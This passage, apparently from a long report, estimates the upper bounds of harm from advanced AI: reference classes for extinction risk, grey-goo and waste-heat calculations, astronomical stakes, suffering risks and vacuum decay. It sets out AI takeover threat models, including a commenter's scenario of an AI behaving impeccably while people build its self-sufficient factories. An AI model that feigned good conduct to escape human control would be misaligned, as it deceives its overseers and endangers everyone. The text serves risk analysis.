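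### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will turn out. Forecasters often begin with one because people who reason only from the details of a case tend to be overconfident. Zach Freitas-Groff applies the method to AI more capable than humans. He collects several classes that its arrival might belong to, and estimates how often members of each class caused extinction, or what share of resources they came to control. He then averages the estimates, giving more weight to the classes he finds most informative.

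His figures for the first fifty years after such an AI arrives include the following weighted averages:

| Reference class | Chance of human extinction | Share of resources controlled |
|---|---|---|
| New species far more capable than existing ones | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Earlier technologies | 3.9% | 13.7% (chance of transforming society) |
| Products with serious defects | 2.3% | not estimated |
| AI systems to date | 0.07% | 30.5% (share of the economy) |
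| Known threats to human survival, such as asteroids | 0.005% | not estimated |
| Governments and corporations | not estimated | 20% |

The highest estimate of extinction is over 1,200 times the lowest. Even within a class, the estimate depends heavily on what one counts. About half of all megafauna (very large animal) species died out after humans reached their part of the world, so the extinction rate is 50 per cent if humans are the only relevant example of a highly capable species. Freitas-Groff also considers the eight living great ape species as a class. As far as he knows, the other seven have caused no extinctions, so he divides 50 per cent by eight and gets 6.25 per cent. Dividing by some 450 primate species instead gives 0.11 per cent.

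Neither choice is clearly right. Humans alone are a sample of one, chosen because they did so much damage. But averaging in hundreds of monkey species seems odd if the question is what happens when something more capable than humans arrives.

The harm also depends on how fast an AI changes the world. The megafauna extinctions in Freitas-Groff's data took place over some 36,000 years. An AI that worked at the pace of a biological species would cause practically no extinctions in fifty years, but if its pace depended on how much computation it performed, fifty years might be enough to match everything humans have done. Freitas-Groff gives these two possibilities equal weight.

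For earlier technologies, he has to estimate the rate of something that has never happened. He starts from a standard assumption about unknown rates, the Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, which puts extra weight on rates near 0 and 1. After n threatening inventions and no extinctions, this gives an estimated rate of

0.5 ÷ (n + 1).

Seven inventions would give 6.25 per cent and 81 would give 0.6 per cent, close to the highest and lowest figures he reports. Both estimates use the same historical evidence, that nobody has invented anything that killed everyone. They differ because the number of inventions depends on how they are grouped, such as whether all nuclear weapons count as one invention or several.

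Freitas-Groff rightly calls the exercise rough. His average for AI's share of the economy, 30.5 per cent, cannot be right, because it is lower than the smallest estimate he lists, 34.3 per cent. His average for extinction after the arrival of a more capable species is 6.7 per cent in the summary but 8.2 per cent in the main text. Neither problem affects his broad conclusions. Depending on how he combines the reference classes, his estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for the chance of human extinction by 2070, and from 5 to 60 per cent for the share of human resources under AI control. He concludes that the danger is not far-fetched, but that most reference classes don't support a chance of extinction above 50 per cent.

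These are estimates of how likely extinction is, so they are weaker evidence about the ceiling. If one species has wiped out others, then doing so is possible, even if the average includes many monkeys that have not. Freitas-Groff also thinks that comparisons with asteroids and similar threats underestimate the risk from AI, because killing every human by accident is difficult and an AI could do it on purpose.

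### Three questions for any analogy

These comparisons are more reliable when the same cause could apply to AI. Smallpox helped Cortés, but an AI would not bring new diseases just by arriving. Humans overtook chimpanzees by accumulating knowledge, which AIs might also do, so that comparison is stronger, provided it concerns a large population of AIs rather than one clever machine.

How the cases were chosen also matters. People remember Cortés because he won, and they compare AI with humans rather than chimpanzees because humans came to dominate the planet.

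Finally, most of these cases show dominance rather than total destruction. The Aztec and Inca empires fell, but millions of their descendants are alive today. Gorillas and chimpanzees also survive, although humans could probably exterminate them if they tried. The megafauna are the main exception, but the climate was changing at the same time, and the victims were mostly animals that bred slowly and could not organise a defence.

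Dominance can also be harder to achieve than destruction. The Asian Review of Books quotes Sharman's observation that the United States has had more defeats than victories against non-Western forces over the last half-century. It failed to control the countries where it was defeated, even though it always had enough nuclear weapons to destroy them.

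## Calculations about self-replicating machines on Earth

A self-replicating machine builds copies of itself from materials and energy in its surroundings. Somebody would have to make only the first one, which would avoid most of the cost of plants like the Manhattan Project's. If the number of machines doubled every day, there would be over a billion after a month. An AI with one such machine could do without a government's factories, so its lack of resources would protect people much less.

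MIRI thinks people underestimate exponential growth, since it takes surprisingly few doublings for something undetectable to be everywhere. The doublings can't continue forever, and physics gives some idea of what would stop them.

### Factories that already exist

Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that nature is full of self-replicating machines. A single-celled alga, about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, is a solar-powered factory that copies itself. Many strains double in number every ten to twenty hours, and one recently developed strain takes just over two. Algae also contain ribosomes, molecular machines that build whatever protein their genetic instructions specify, and essentially the same ribosomes build the proteins in porcupines and fruit flies.

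Algae prove that a machine can copy itself quickly using sunlight and simple materials, but not that one could consume the living world, since algae haven't done so in billions of years. They run short of nutrients such as iron, and other organisms eat them. A machine would have to escape these limits to do far more damage.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect engineers to do better than algae because evolution is a poor designer. It is slow, for one thing. In a population of N, a mutation that improves reproduction by a fraction s takes about

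2 ln(N) ÷ s

generations to spread to everyone. With a 3 per cent advantage and a population of 100,000, that is 768 generations. Evolution also can't go back and start again with a better plan. The nerve that operates a giraffe's larynx runs all the way down the neck and back up again, a distance of fifteen feet, because giraffes inherited the layout from fish, in which the route was direct. Improvements that require several changes at once, each of them useless alone, hardly ever evolve.

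Proteins, evolution's main building material, are also weak. They hold their folded shape mostly through forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond or iron. This makes it easier for random mutations to produce useful new proteins, but an engineer could choose a stronger material. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Drexler's book *Nanosystems* (1992), which describes designs for tiny factories that could double in number every hour.

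Engineers have built machines that beat living things at particular tasks. Aircraft, for example, can carry ten thousand times as much as the strongest birds. But aircraft can't gather their own fuel or reproduce, and they need a whole economy to build and maintain them. Engineers have not come close to beating biology at self-replication in the wild.

### From one machine to the whole biosphere

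Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, calculated how fast self-replicating machines could consume all life on Earth, a scenario usually called "grey goo". Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, starts with a single machine of about 70 million atoms, which weighs 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg. Living things contain about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of carbon, so he takes that as the greatest mass of carbon-based machines they could supply. To reach it, the initial mass has to grow by a factor of 7 × 10³², which takes about 109 doublings.

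If nothing limits growth, the mass after time t is

M = M₀ × e^(t/τ),

where M₀ is the starting mass and τ is the replication time, the time a machine needs to build its own mass. Solving for t gives

t = τ × ln(7 × 10³²) ≈ 76τ.

The answer is 76 replication times rather than 109 because the formula assumes that every new part starts working as soon as it is finished. If each copy has to be complete before it starts working, the process takes 109. Freitas thinks the shortest plausible replication time is about 100 seconds, so the biosphere would last two or three hours. Even if the machines replicated only as fast as the fastest bacteria, which divide every 15 to 20 minutes, it would last less than two days.

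Those figures are unrealistically short because they leave out everything that would slow the machines down, including the time they need to spread. A machine drifting on the wind at 10 metres per second takes about 23 days to get halfway round the world. Starting from more places would shorten this time, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of starting places.

Self-replicating machines would also need the right chemical elements. Drexler's designs contain up to 8 per cent sulphur, while the human body, which Freitas uses to represent living matter, contains 0.2 per cent. Waiting for enough sulphur could make replication up to 41 times slower, increasing a two-hour replication time to three and a half days. Freitas expects better designs to avoid most such shortages.

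The machines would eat living things rather than the whole planet because wood and flesh provide both carbon and fuel, while ordinary rock contains very little usable energy. The natural radioactivity in rock supplies at most about three trillionths of the power that current designs need. Even living matter might not supply enough energy to turn all its carbon into machines, but the machines would still destroy whatever they consumed.

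### Twenty months of heat

Freitas considers waste heat the most restrictive physical limit. He estimates that building a kilogram of machines would release about 100 megajoules, roughly as much as burning five kilograms of wood. The Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it into space at a rate of

P = 4πR²εσT⁴,

where R is the Earth's radius, T is its surface temperature in kelvins, σ is a physical constant and ε measures how well the surface radiates. In his simplified model, which has no greenhouse effect, the Earth balances the Sun's heat at 281 K, or 8°C. If it warms by 4°C, it can radiate an extra 10¹⁶ watts.

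Living things weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg in total. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, converting them would release 5 × 10²³ joules. The time needed to radiate this away is

5 × 10²³ ÷ 10¹⁶ = 5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 19 months, which Freitas rounds to 20.

By his own reasoning, this covers only the last doubling. Once the machines reach the heat limit, each doubling has to take twice as long as the one before. The earlier slow doublings therefore together take about as long as the last one, so the whole slow phase would take over three years.

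A larger error in the other direction makes the estimate too long. The figure of 100 megajoules is for each kilogram of finished machine, but Freitas multiplies it by the mass of all living things, only 23 per cent of which is carbon that could become machines. Half of those machines would already exist before the last doubling. With these corrections, the last doubling takes about two months and the whole slow phase takes four to five months, so the figure of twenty months is only a rough guide. The corrected times don't count any heat from breaking down the leftover material.

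Machines that wasted less energy could replicate much faster. Drexler thinks that, in theory, careful designs might release a thousandth as much heat, which would cut Freitas's 19 months to about 14 hours. Freitas replies that no known design comes close, and that early machines are unlikely to be much more efficient than living cells, which release about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they capture.

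The heat limit also protects people less than it seems to, although the heat does make the process hard to hide. The limit restricts how fast the machines can work without warming the planet by more than a chosen amount. On Freitas's figures, the last doubling could take only 12 days if the average temperature reached the boiling point of water, and everyone would be dead well before it got that hot.

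### Would anyone notice in time?

Freitas was optimistic because he thought the machines could be detected. Fast replication would give off noticeable heat, and he recommended that satellites monitor the whole surface of the Earth for it. Slow replication would take years, which would give people time to find the machines by taking samples. If it were slow enough, living things might even regrow as fast as the machines consumed them, since they can regrow between 0.4 and 10 per cent of their total mass each year. He also called for an immediate international moratorium on building artificial replicators that could forage for themselves.

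He thought defenders would have the advantage once they had found the machines. They could stockpile their own machines in advance, and these wouldn't need to copy themselves. Disabling a machine also generally takes less energy and material than building one.

But he assumed that the defenders' technology would be as good as the attackers'. That is reasonable if many countries develop it at about the same pace. If an AI had the technology first, people might see the planet warming in satellite images but have nothing they could use against the machines causing it.

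*If Anyone Builds It* cites Freitas for the more alarming claim that replicators living on sunlight and air could black out the sky in less than three days while also consuming the entire biosphere. This combines two of his scenarios. His airborne machines do block the sunlight in two days, but they take their carbon from the atmosphere rather than from living things, and the two days exclude the time they would need to spread round the world. The scenario still weakens his hopes for detection, because by the time the machines blocked 1 per cent of the sunlight, which instruments could detect, only three and a half hours would remain before the blackout. His proposed defence could clear the air in about a day, but it requires 88 kg of defensive machines to be ready at each of a million sites.

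Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that Freitas's numbers are neither upper nor lower limits. Freitas gave his machines heavy shielding because he accepted Drexler's assumption that a single hit from radiation would disable a machine. Yudkowsky and Soares say this assumption is false. They suggest that the fastest possible time to consume the biosphere, starting from one replicator, might be anything from three hours to thirty days, and is almost surely not three years.

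Three hours is hard to believe, because the machines would have to travel halfway round the world at about 1,850 metres per second, over five times the speed of sound. Thirty days requires more plausible travel speeds, but on Freitas's heat figures, machines working that fast would heat the Earth to about the boiling point of water unless they were much more efficient than he expected.

### Heat from ordinary industry

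Self-replicating machines could also make the Earth uninhabitable without consuming living things. MIRI argues that if an AI expanded its machinery exponentially, waste products and heat from its engineering projects could easily do this within a few months. MIRI gives no calculation, but we can check the claim about heat.

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give a formula for the warming that waste heat would cause:

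ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1].

Here T₀ is the present surface temperature, Q is the waste heat per square metre, S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere and A is the fraction of sunlight that the Earth reflects, about 0.3. Humanity now produces about 0.04 watts of waste heat per square metre, which warms the planet by roughly a hundredth of a degree.

The formula implies that a further 10°C of warming would take about 870 times today's waste heat, or just under ten doublings. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) sets the limit at a surface temperature of 100°C, which would take about 10,800 times today's waste heat, or between thirteen and fourteen doublings. Balbi and Lingam find that if energy use grew by about 1 per cent a year, the Earth would become uninhabitable within roughly a thousand years.

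An AI's industry might grow much faster. Forethought thinks the number of robots could plausibly double within months, with the growth rates of living things as a guide to how fast industry might eventually go. The forum essay *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* cites an estimate by Carl Feynman that robotic factories could copy themselves in about five weeks. Starting from today's waste heat, the formula gives these times:

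| Doubling time | Time to 10°C of warming | Time to a surface temperature of 100°C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day (slower than many algae) | 10 days | 13 days |
| 5 weeks (Feynman's robotic factories) | 11 months | 15 months |
| 1 year | 10 years | 13 years |
| 70 years (growth of 1% a year) | 680 years | 930 years |

An AI that already controlled an industry as big as the whole world's would have to double it every week to boil the Earth's surface in three months. If it started with a millionth of that, it would need another twenty doublings, and every doubling would have to take less than three days. MIRI's timescale therefore requires machinery whose growth rate is closer to that of algae than to that of factories.

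The formula also gives the temperature at which the Earth would eventually settle, but the oceans would take a long time to reach it. Even with 10,800 times today's waste heat, warming all their water by one degree would take most of a year. The air and the land, where people live, would heat up much faster.

Heating the surface to 100°C would also take more power than all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so the AI would probably need an energy source like nuclear fusion. Balbi and Lingam explain that solar panels cause less warming, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. By their equations, covering the whole planet with perfectly black panels would warm it by about 27°C. It would also leave no light for crops, so hunger would be a greater danger to people than the heat.

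Other damage would start sooner. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) argues that even a tenfold expansion of industry on the Earth's surface would greatly harm ecosystems. Factories that doubled every five weeks would grow tenfold in four months. This only partly supports MIRI's claim, because great harm to ecosystems is much less than making the planet uninhabitable.

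### Can anyone build them?

Yudkowsky called the machines in his lower-bound scenario "diamondoid bacteria". Nobody has built such a machine, and scientists disagree about whether anybody could. The idea comes from Drexler, who proposed tiny factories that would build objects by guiding molecules into exact positions.

GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, an overview from 2015, found no scientific consensus on whether such manufacturing was feasible even in principle. In an earlier report, the US National Academy of Sciences had identified no specific flaws in Drexler's calculations, but did not consider them a reliable guide to what manufacturing could eventually do. Britain's Royal Society said it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. Nobody GiveWell interviewed suggested that Drexler's well-known public argument with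 the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley had settled the question.

Laboratory work has made little progress. In the early 2000s, Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle started a collaboration through which they hoped to have working factories on the market by 2030. One of their first goals was to deposit a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool for doing this failed four times out of five in an early set of simulations, but succeeded every time in a later set.

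The only experimental group in the collaboration, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, abandoned diamond after ten months. Diamond surfaces are so hard to image at atomic scale that the researchers would not have known whether they had succeeded. They did make a tiny mechanical switch on silicon, but they never assembled anything.

A small, poorly funded project is weak evidence of what a superintelligence could do with years of work. But the theorists did not foresee the problem that stopped them, which counts against Yudkowsky and Soares's guess that an AI could design these machines mostly by thinking.

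Some sceptics go further and argue that any microscopic machine able to survive in the wild would end up resembling a cell. Metal parts that small would corrode quickly. Dry parts would stick together, because the forces between surfaces matter much more at that scale, and a machine that kept a vacuum inside would leak. Filling the machine with water would let the parts move, but heat would shake them constantly, making them very difficult to position precisely. The sceptics think the machine would then need flexible molecules to control its chemistry, much like the enzymes in cells.

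Drexler's supporters reply that his factories would not need enzymes, because they would control reactions by holding molecules in place, and that *Nanosystems* answers several of the other objections. They may be right about a sealed factory supplied with purified ingredients. Drexler told GiveWell that he was less certain about free-moving assemblers than about such factories. The sceptics' case is strongest against the kind of machine that grey goo requires, which would have to digest leaves and insects in the rain.

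Drexler also says that grey goo could not arise by accident, because someone would have to design it deliberately. *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (2015) reports that machines directed by a central computer would probably be cheaper and safer for manufacturing, so companies would have little commercial reason to design grey goo. These are reasons to worry less about careless companies, but not about an AI that wanted to cause harm.

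### Larger machines and altered organisms

*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, whose author admits to knowing little physics, argues that none of this matters very much. Even if tiny machines could never outdo cells, an AI might alter living things to do industrial work, or build ordinary robotic factories that make more factories. Either could end its dependence on people. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly say their book's argument does not rely on nanotechnology.

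This is a fair reply, but Yudkowsky chose molecular machines as his example because of the detailed analysis behind them. If such a well-studied route turns out not to work, we should be somewhat less confident that the others would, since fewer people have checked them.

Self-copying factories look feasible in principle. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018), theorists have formally proved that a self-replicating machine can exist, and several NASA-funded studies concluded that at least a limited kind could be built. *Mechanical Self-replication* (2024) describes a set of 19 simple machines, made from a few types of block, that could together build another set. The design is meant to show that the problem is tractable and is not a working machine. *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (2022) says that technologies such as metal 3D printing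 have made partial self-replication, in which people supply the parts that the machines can't make, more realistic than ever.

Those missing parts greatly affect the speed. A commenter on *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* guesses that a machine shop would need about five years to reproduce its own equipment, even leaving out the electronics and other parts it could not realistically make. At that rate, fourteen doublings would take 70 years, compared with about 16 months at Feynman's rate. An AI could improve on the machine shop, but it would have to buy the missing parts from people or persuade them to help until its factories could make everything they needed.

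Factories are also much easier to see than molecules. Another commenter says almost everyone would notice robotic security guards and draw the obvious conclusion. The commenter expects an AI that needed factories to behave impeccably while people built them, and to describe their economic benefits to investors and governments. People could still refuse at that stage, but refusing would no longer be enough to stop the factories once they could mine, build and repair everything without human help.

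## Harm beyond human extinction

An AI could keep operating after the last person had died if it had factories that could mine, build and repair everything without human help. This raises the ceiling on harm only if some harms are worse than extinction. Several writers think some are, because an AI could also destroy the future humanity would otherwise have had, take over other galaxies, or create vast numbers of suffering beings.

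### A million lives for each one today

Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. His judgement rests on the future of humanity, which the survivors of the first war might still have. The number of deaths cannot explain it, because with today's population the second war would kill only 80 million more people than the first.

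Bostrom's conservative figure of 10¹⁶ future lives assumes that a billion people live on Earth at a time for another billion years, each for about 100 years. About 8 billion people are alive now, so extinction would prevent 1.25 million future lives for every person it killed.

This ratio depends heavily on what would have happened without the catastrophe. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that people who had studied the matter typically put the total existential risk this century at 10 to 20 per cent. If humanity faced a 10 per cent risk of extinction in every century from now on, it could expect to last only about another 950 years, and nearly all of the 10¹⁶ lives would disappear from the calculation:

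| What would have happened otherwise | Future lives lost | Future lives lost per person alive today |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion people for a billion years | 8 × 10¹⁶ | 10 million |
| 1 billion people for a billion years | 10¹⁶ | 1.25 million |
| 1 billion people for a million years | 10¹³ | 1,250 |
| 1 billion people, with a 10% risk of extinction each century | about 10¹⁰ | about 1.2 |

The more likely humanity was to lose its future anyway, the less an AI could take away by ending it. Bostrom's figure doesn't account for this, because it describes the future humanity could have rather than the one it should expect.

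He also gives much larger figures for a future in space. He estimates at least 10³⁴ years of life for biological humans in the part of the universe they could reach, and at least 10⁵⁴ years if most future minds ran on computers.

An AI that killed everyone might not destroy all of this value. Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, because he sees no reason why what we value should depend on belonging to a particular species. If the AI's own society flourished in ways we have reason to value, that would make up for part of the loss. But Bostrom warns that a species which evolved to replace us might lack the qualities we care about, and so might machines.

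### People who never exist

Counting future lives this way requires moral assumptions, which Bostrom states openly. He assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value does not depend on when it is lived or on whether the person already exists.

Many people reject the last of these. A couple who decide not to have a third child have not harmed that child, because no such child exists. If the same is true of the 10¹⁶ people who might have lived, extinction harms only those who die in it. The ceiling in deaths is then the present population, about eight billion, plus anyone born during the disaster.

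Someone who takes this view can still think extinction is worse than eight billion separate deaths, because it would also end every culture and leave every shared project unfinished. But these are losses to people who have lived, and they give no reason to multiply the harm by a million.

The objection is hard to apply consistently. Most of us think it would be wrong to create a child who was certain to live in constant agony, even though that child does not exist yet either. Anyone who counts possible misery but not possible happiness needs to explain the difference. Some philosophers try to explain it, while others conclude that possible happiness must count too.

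Two people could agree on everything a superintelligence could do and still differ by a factor of a million on how much harm that would be, so more evidence about AI would not settle their disagreement.

### Thirty grams and a star

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimated what it would take to send self-copying machines to every reachable galaxy. They were considering expansion by humans and aliens, but the same physics applies to a hostile AI. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and automate any task a person can perform.

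The project begins with a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use their power to dig up the planet, throw the material into space and turn half of it into more solar collectors, which supply power for more mining. Even if each batch takes five years to process and put in place, growth is exponential, and Mercury is gone after 31 years. A swarm of collectors then surrounds the Sun and captures a third of its output.

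Electromagnetic launchers use this energy to fire probes at other galaxies. Each probe carries a machine that can land on an asteroid or planet and build whatever is needed, including more probes. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that this machine weighs 30 grams, partly because the smallest acorns weigh about a gram and can build an oak tree. Their upper limit is 500 tons, from a detailed design published in 1980. Most of the probe's weight is the rocket that slows it down at its destination.

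| Rocket for slowing down | Speed (share of light speed) | Probe mass | Galaxies within reach | Launch time with a 30-gram machine | Launch time with a 500-ton machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

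The launch times assume that the whole swarm does nothing else. Armstrong and Sandberg consider rocket efficiency and dust the weakest parts of their design. A probe with a final mass of m₁ needs a starting mass of

m₀ = m₁ × exp(artanh(v) ÷ u),

where v is the speed it has to lose and u is the speed of the rocket's exhaust, both as fractions of the speed of light. For the fission rocket, v is 0.5 and u is about 0.04, so the probe has to start out a million times heavier than the machine it delivers. If the rocket were only a quarter as efficient, u would halve and the probe would have to be another million times heavier. Launching the whole fleet would then take more than 50 years instead of half an hour, which is still a very short time compared with the journey.

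Dust could be a bigger problem, because at 99 per cent of light speed even a tiny grain would destroy a probe. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about 31 probes would have to be launched towards the most distant galaxies for one to arrive, and they allow for 40. The number needed grows exponentially with the amount of dust, so ten times as much dust would raise it to 31¹⁰, or about 800 trillion. The slower probes need fewer than two launches per arrival, which would rise to at most about a thousand with ten times as much dust.

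Energy therefore seems unlikely to prevent expansion between galaxies. It is much more doubtful that a machine capable of it could be built. Nobody has built anything that can copy itself from asteroid rock, and this machine would have to start working after a journey of millions or even billions of years.

### A limit of 16.5 billion light years

Even an AI that could build such machines could not reach most of the universe, because the expansion of space is accelerating. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates how far any influence from Earth could ever spread, using distances as they are today to remove the effect of later expansion.

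Light that set out at the Big Bang could eventually reach galaxies that are now 62.9 billion light years away, but no further, however long it travelled. By now it has covered 46.4 billion light years of that distance. Light that sets out today has missed that part of the journey, so the furthest it can ever get is

62.9 − 46.4 = 16.5 billion light years.

Beyond that distance, space expands too fast for light from Earth ever to arrive. Nothing travels faster than light, so an AI on Earth could not affect anything further away.

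Ord estimates that this region contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of those we can currently observe. Its total energy is around 10⁷⁰ joules, but most of that is dark energy, which drives the universe's expansion and which nobody knows how to use. Volume depends on the cube of distance, so an AI travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter.

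This gives a finite limit on harm, because a finite region contains a finite amount of matter and energy that could be used to make minds or be denied to others. The limit is higher than the amount of energy alone suggests, because the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to temperature, and the universe is cooling. A civilisation that waited over a trillion years, until the temperature stopped falling at about 10⁻³⁰ kelvins, might in principle do about 10³⁰ times as much computing with the same energy. Ord warns that no real computer may be able to work at that temperature.

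The limit depends on the standard account of dark energy being right. If the universe's expansion did not keep accelerating, there might be no limit on how many galaxies an AI could eventually reach. Ord suggests that its resources might still be finite, because most matter would probably decay before the AI reached it, and the AI would eventually meet other civilisations with similar plans.

His figures also show why recovery matters so much to people who care about the long-term future. Each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach, which is only one five-billionth of the reachable total. A civilisation that collapsed and began expanding a million years late would lose about 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies, whereas extinction might mean losing all of them.

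### The empty sky

If expansion between galaxies is possible, another civilisation might already have done it. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us by now from about 2.6 million galaxies if they had left two billion years ago. For probes that left five billion years ago at 99 per cent of light speed, the figure is 388 million. Yet astronomers have seen no sign of anyone, a puzzle called the Fermi paradox after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked in 1950 where everybody was. One possible answer is that such journeys can't be made, which would greatly lower the ceiling on harm.

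Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue instead, in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, that we may well be alone. They explain the mistake behind the paradox with a simplified example. Suppose that intelligent life arises at a star only if nine things all happen, each with a probability somewhere between 0 and 0.2. If we use the middle value of 0.1 for all nine, the chance for each star is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and an empty galaxy would be almost impossible. But if each probability is equally likely to be anywhere in its range, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time, because a few very low values are enough to make intelligent life extremely rare.

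Scientists are far more uncertain than this, especially about how life begins. When Sandberg and colleagues allow for that uncertainty, they get a 52 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe, before considering that we have seen no sign of other civilisations. Including that evidence raises the chances to between 53 and 99.6 per cent for the galaxy and between 39 and 85 per cent for the observable universe, depending on which observations they use. They conclude that the lack of any sign mainly suggests that life is rare, and is only very weak evidence that interstellar travel is impossible.

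The highest of these figures can't be used to show that expansion is possible, because they come from a model in which civilisations do spread between stars. The figures from before the update avoid this problem. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that expansion is possible, and assumes that any other civilisation in the observable universe would already have spread far enough for us to notice. An empty sky then has a probability of 38 per cent if expansion is possible and 100 per cent if it is not. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that expansion is possible falls to

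(0.9 × 0.38) ÷ (0.9 × 0.38 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.77.

That is a noticeable fall, but it rests on an assumption about as unfavourable to expansion as possible. Most civilisations might be too young or too far away, or might prefer to stay hidden. The evidence would be stronger if scientists found that life starts easily and usually leads to intelligence, because the empty sky would then be much harder to explain without some obstacle to expansion.

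Aliens would also raise the ceiling on harm. If other galaxies were inhabited, an AI that spread to them could kill more beings than the entire human population. The ceiling would therefore be higher even for people who give no weight to lives that never begin.

### Minds made to suffer

An AI could also do more harm than human extinction by creating beings that suffer. These beings would exist, so the objection about people who never exist does not apply. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* defines suffering risks, or s-risks, as risks of events that cause suffering in cosmically significant amounts. Future of Life Institute's *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* places them on an extended version of Bostrom's chart of disasters, at a level of severity beyond death called "hellish".

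Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that such risks, called s-risks, are comparable to extinction in both severity and probability. They think that superintelligence could either cause this suffering or help prevent it, and that people with very different values share an interest in preventing it.

The case for comparable severity rests mostly on scale. Extinction would cause suffering to at most the eight billion people who died, and would then end human suffering. An AI that made new minds would not have this limit. If Bostrom's figure of 10⁵⁴ years of life on computers is right, and only one part in 10³⁰ of it were misery, there would be 10²⁴ years of misery, over a trillion times the combined lifespans of everyone now on Earth.

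This calculation depends on software being able to feel pain, and nobody knows whether it can. Bostrom's figure is for detailed copies of human brains, and even a perfect copy might feel nothing. Forethought lists digital beings that deserve moral consideration among the challenges fast AI progress could bring, so some researchers take the possibility seriously, but that doesn't show such beings could exist. If only living bodies can suffer, an AI would have to grow and feed them, and the ceiling on harm would be far lower. It could still be very high if the AI could settle other planets, since Bostrom's estimate of 10³⁴ years of life was for biological humans.

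The AI would also need some reason to cause suffering or to let it happen. Center on Long-Term Risk distinguishes three routes:

- Suffering could be a side effect of some large project. An AI might, for example, run billions of detailed simulations of people to predict how they would behave, without caring whether the simulations felt anything.
- Someone who controlled vast resources could cause it on purpose, out of cruelty or to carry out a threat.
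- It could arise without anyone's involvement, as the suffering of wild animals does now.

An AI's motives affect how likely it is to cause harm worse than extinction, but not how much harm it could cause. A system that could fill a galaxy with happy minds could also fill it with miserable ones. Sotala and Gloor's claim about severity is therefore easier to defend than their claim about probability. An AI indifferent to people might kill them simply to take the land and energy they used. It would have less reason to create minds that suffered, unless they were useful to it.

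### Could an experiment destroy space itself?

Physicists do not know whether the vacuum, the state of empty space, has the lowest possible energy. If it does not, a tiny region might in principle drop to a lower-energy state. The change would then spread outwards at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Bostrom mentions in passing that such a change could already be spreading towards us from a distant galaxy.

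In 1983 the astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees considered whether a particle accelerator could set this off. They argued that it could not, because cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been colliding naturally for billions of years at much higher energies. When a particle of energy E hits a proton at rest, the energy available in the collision is about

√(2 × E × mc²),

where mc² is the energy of the proton's own mass, about 10⁹ electronvolts. The most energetic cosmic rays have at least 10²⁰ electronvolts, which makes more than 4 × 10¹⁴ available. The Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful accelerator yet built, reaches about 1.4 × 10¹³, roughly a thirtieth as much.

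This argument is in one way stronger than the calculation that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, because it does not require understanding the reaction in detail. If collisions like those in an accelerator could destroy the vacuum, natural collisions should have done so long ago. A decay that began in any of the many galaxies near enough for its effects to have reached us would have destroyed the Earth.

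But we could not have observed such a disaster, since nobody would have survived it. Max Tegmark and Bostrom addressed this problem in 2005 using the date the Earth formed. If disasters that wiped out whole regions of space were common, most observers would find themselves on planets that had formed early, before a disaster was likely to have struck. The Earth formed fairly late, about nine billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded from this, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that natural disasters of this kind happen less than once in a billion years on average.

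Both arguments apply only to natural events. A superintelligence might one day build a device that reaches higher energies than any cosmic ray, or that concentrates energy in a way no natural collision does. Evidence from cosmic rays can't rule out that such a device could trigger vacuum decay, but nobody has shown that it could, so vacuum decay can't serve as a lower-bound scenario.

Bostrom points out that when an analysis finds that a disaster is very unlikely, most of the remaining risk may come from the chance that the analysis is wrong. Suppose a safety study puts the risk of an experiment causing a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the study is seriously flawed, and in that case the risk of disaster is one in a thousand. The real risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the study's figure.

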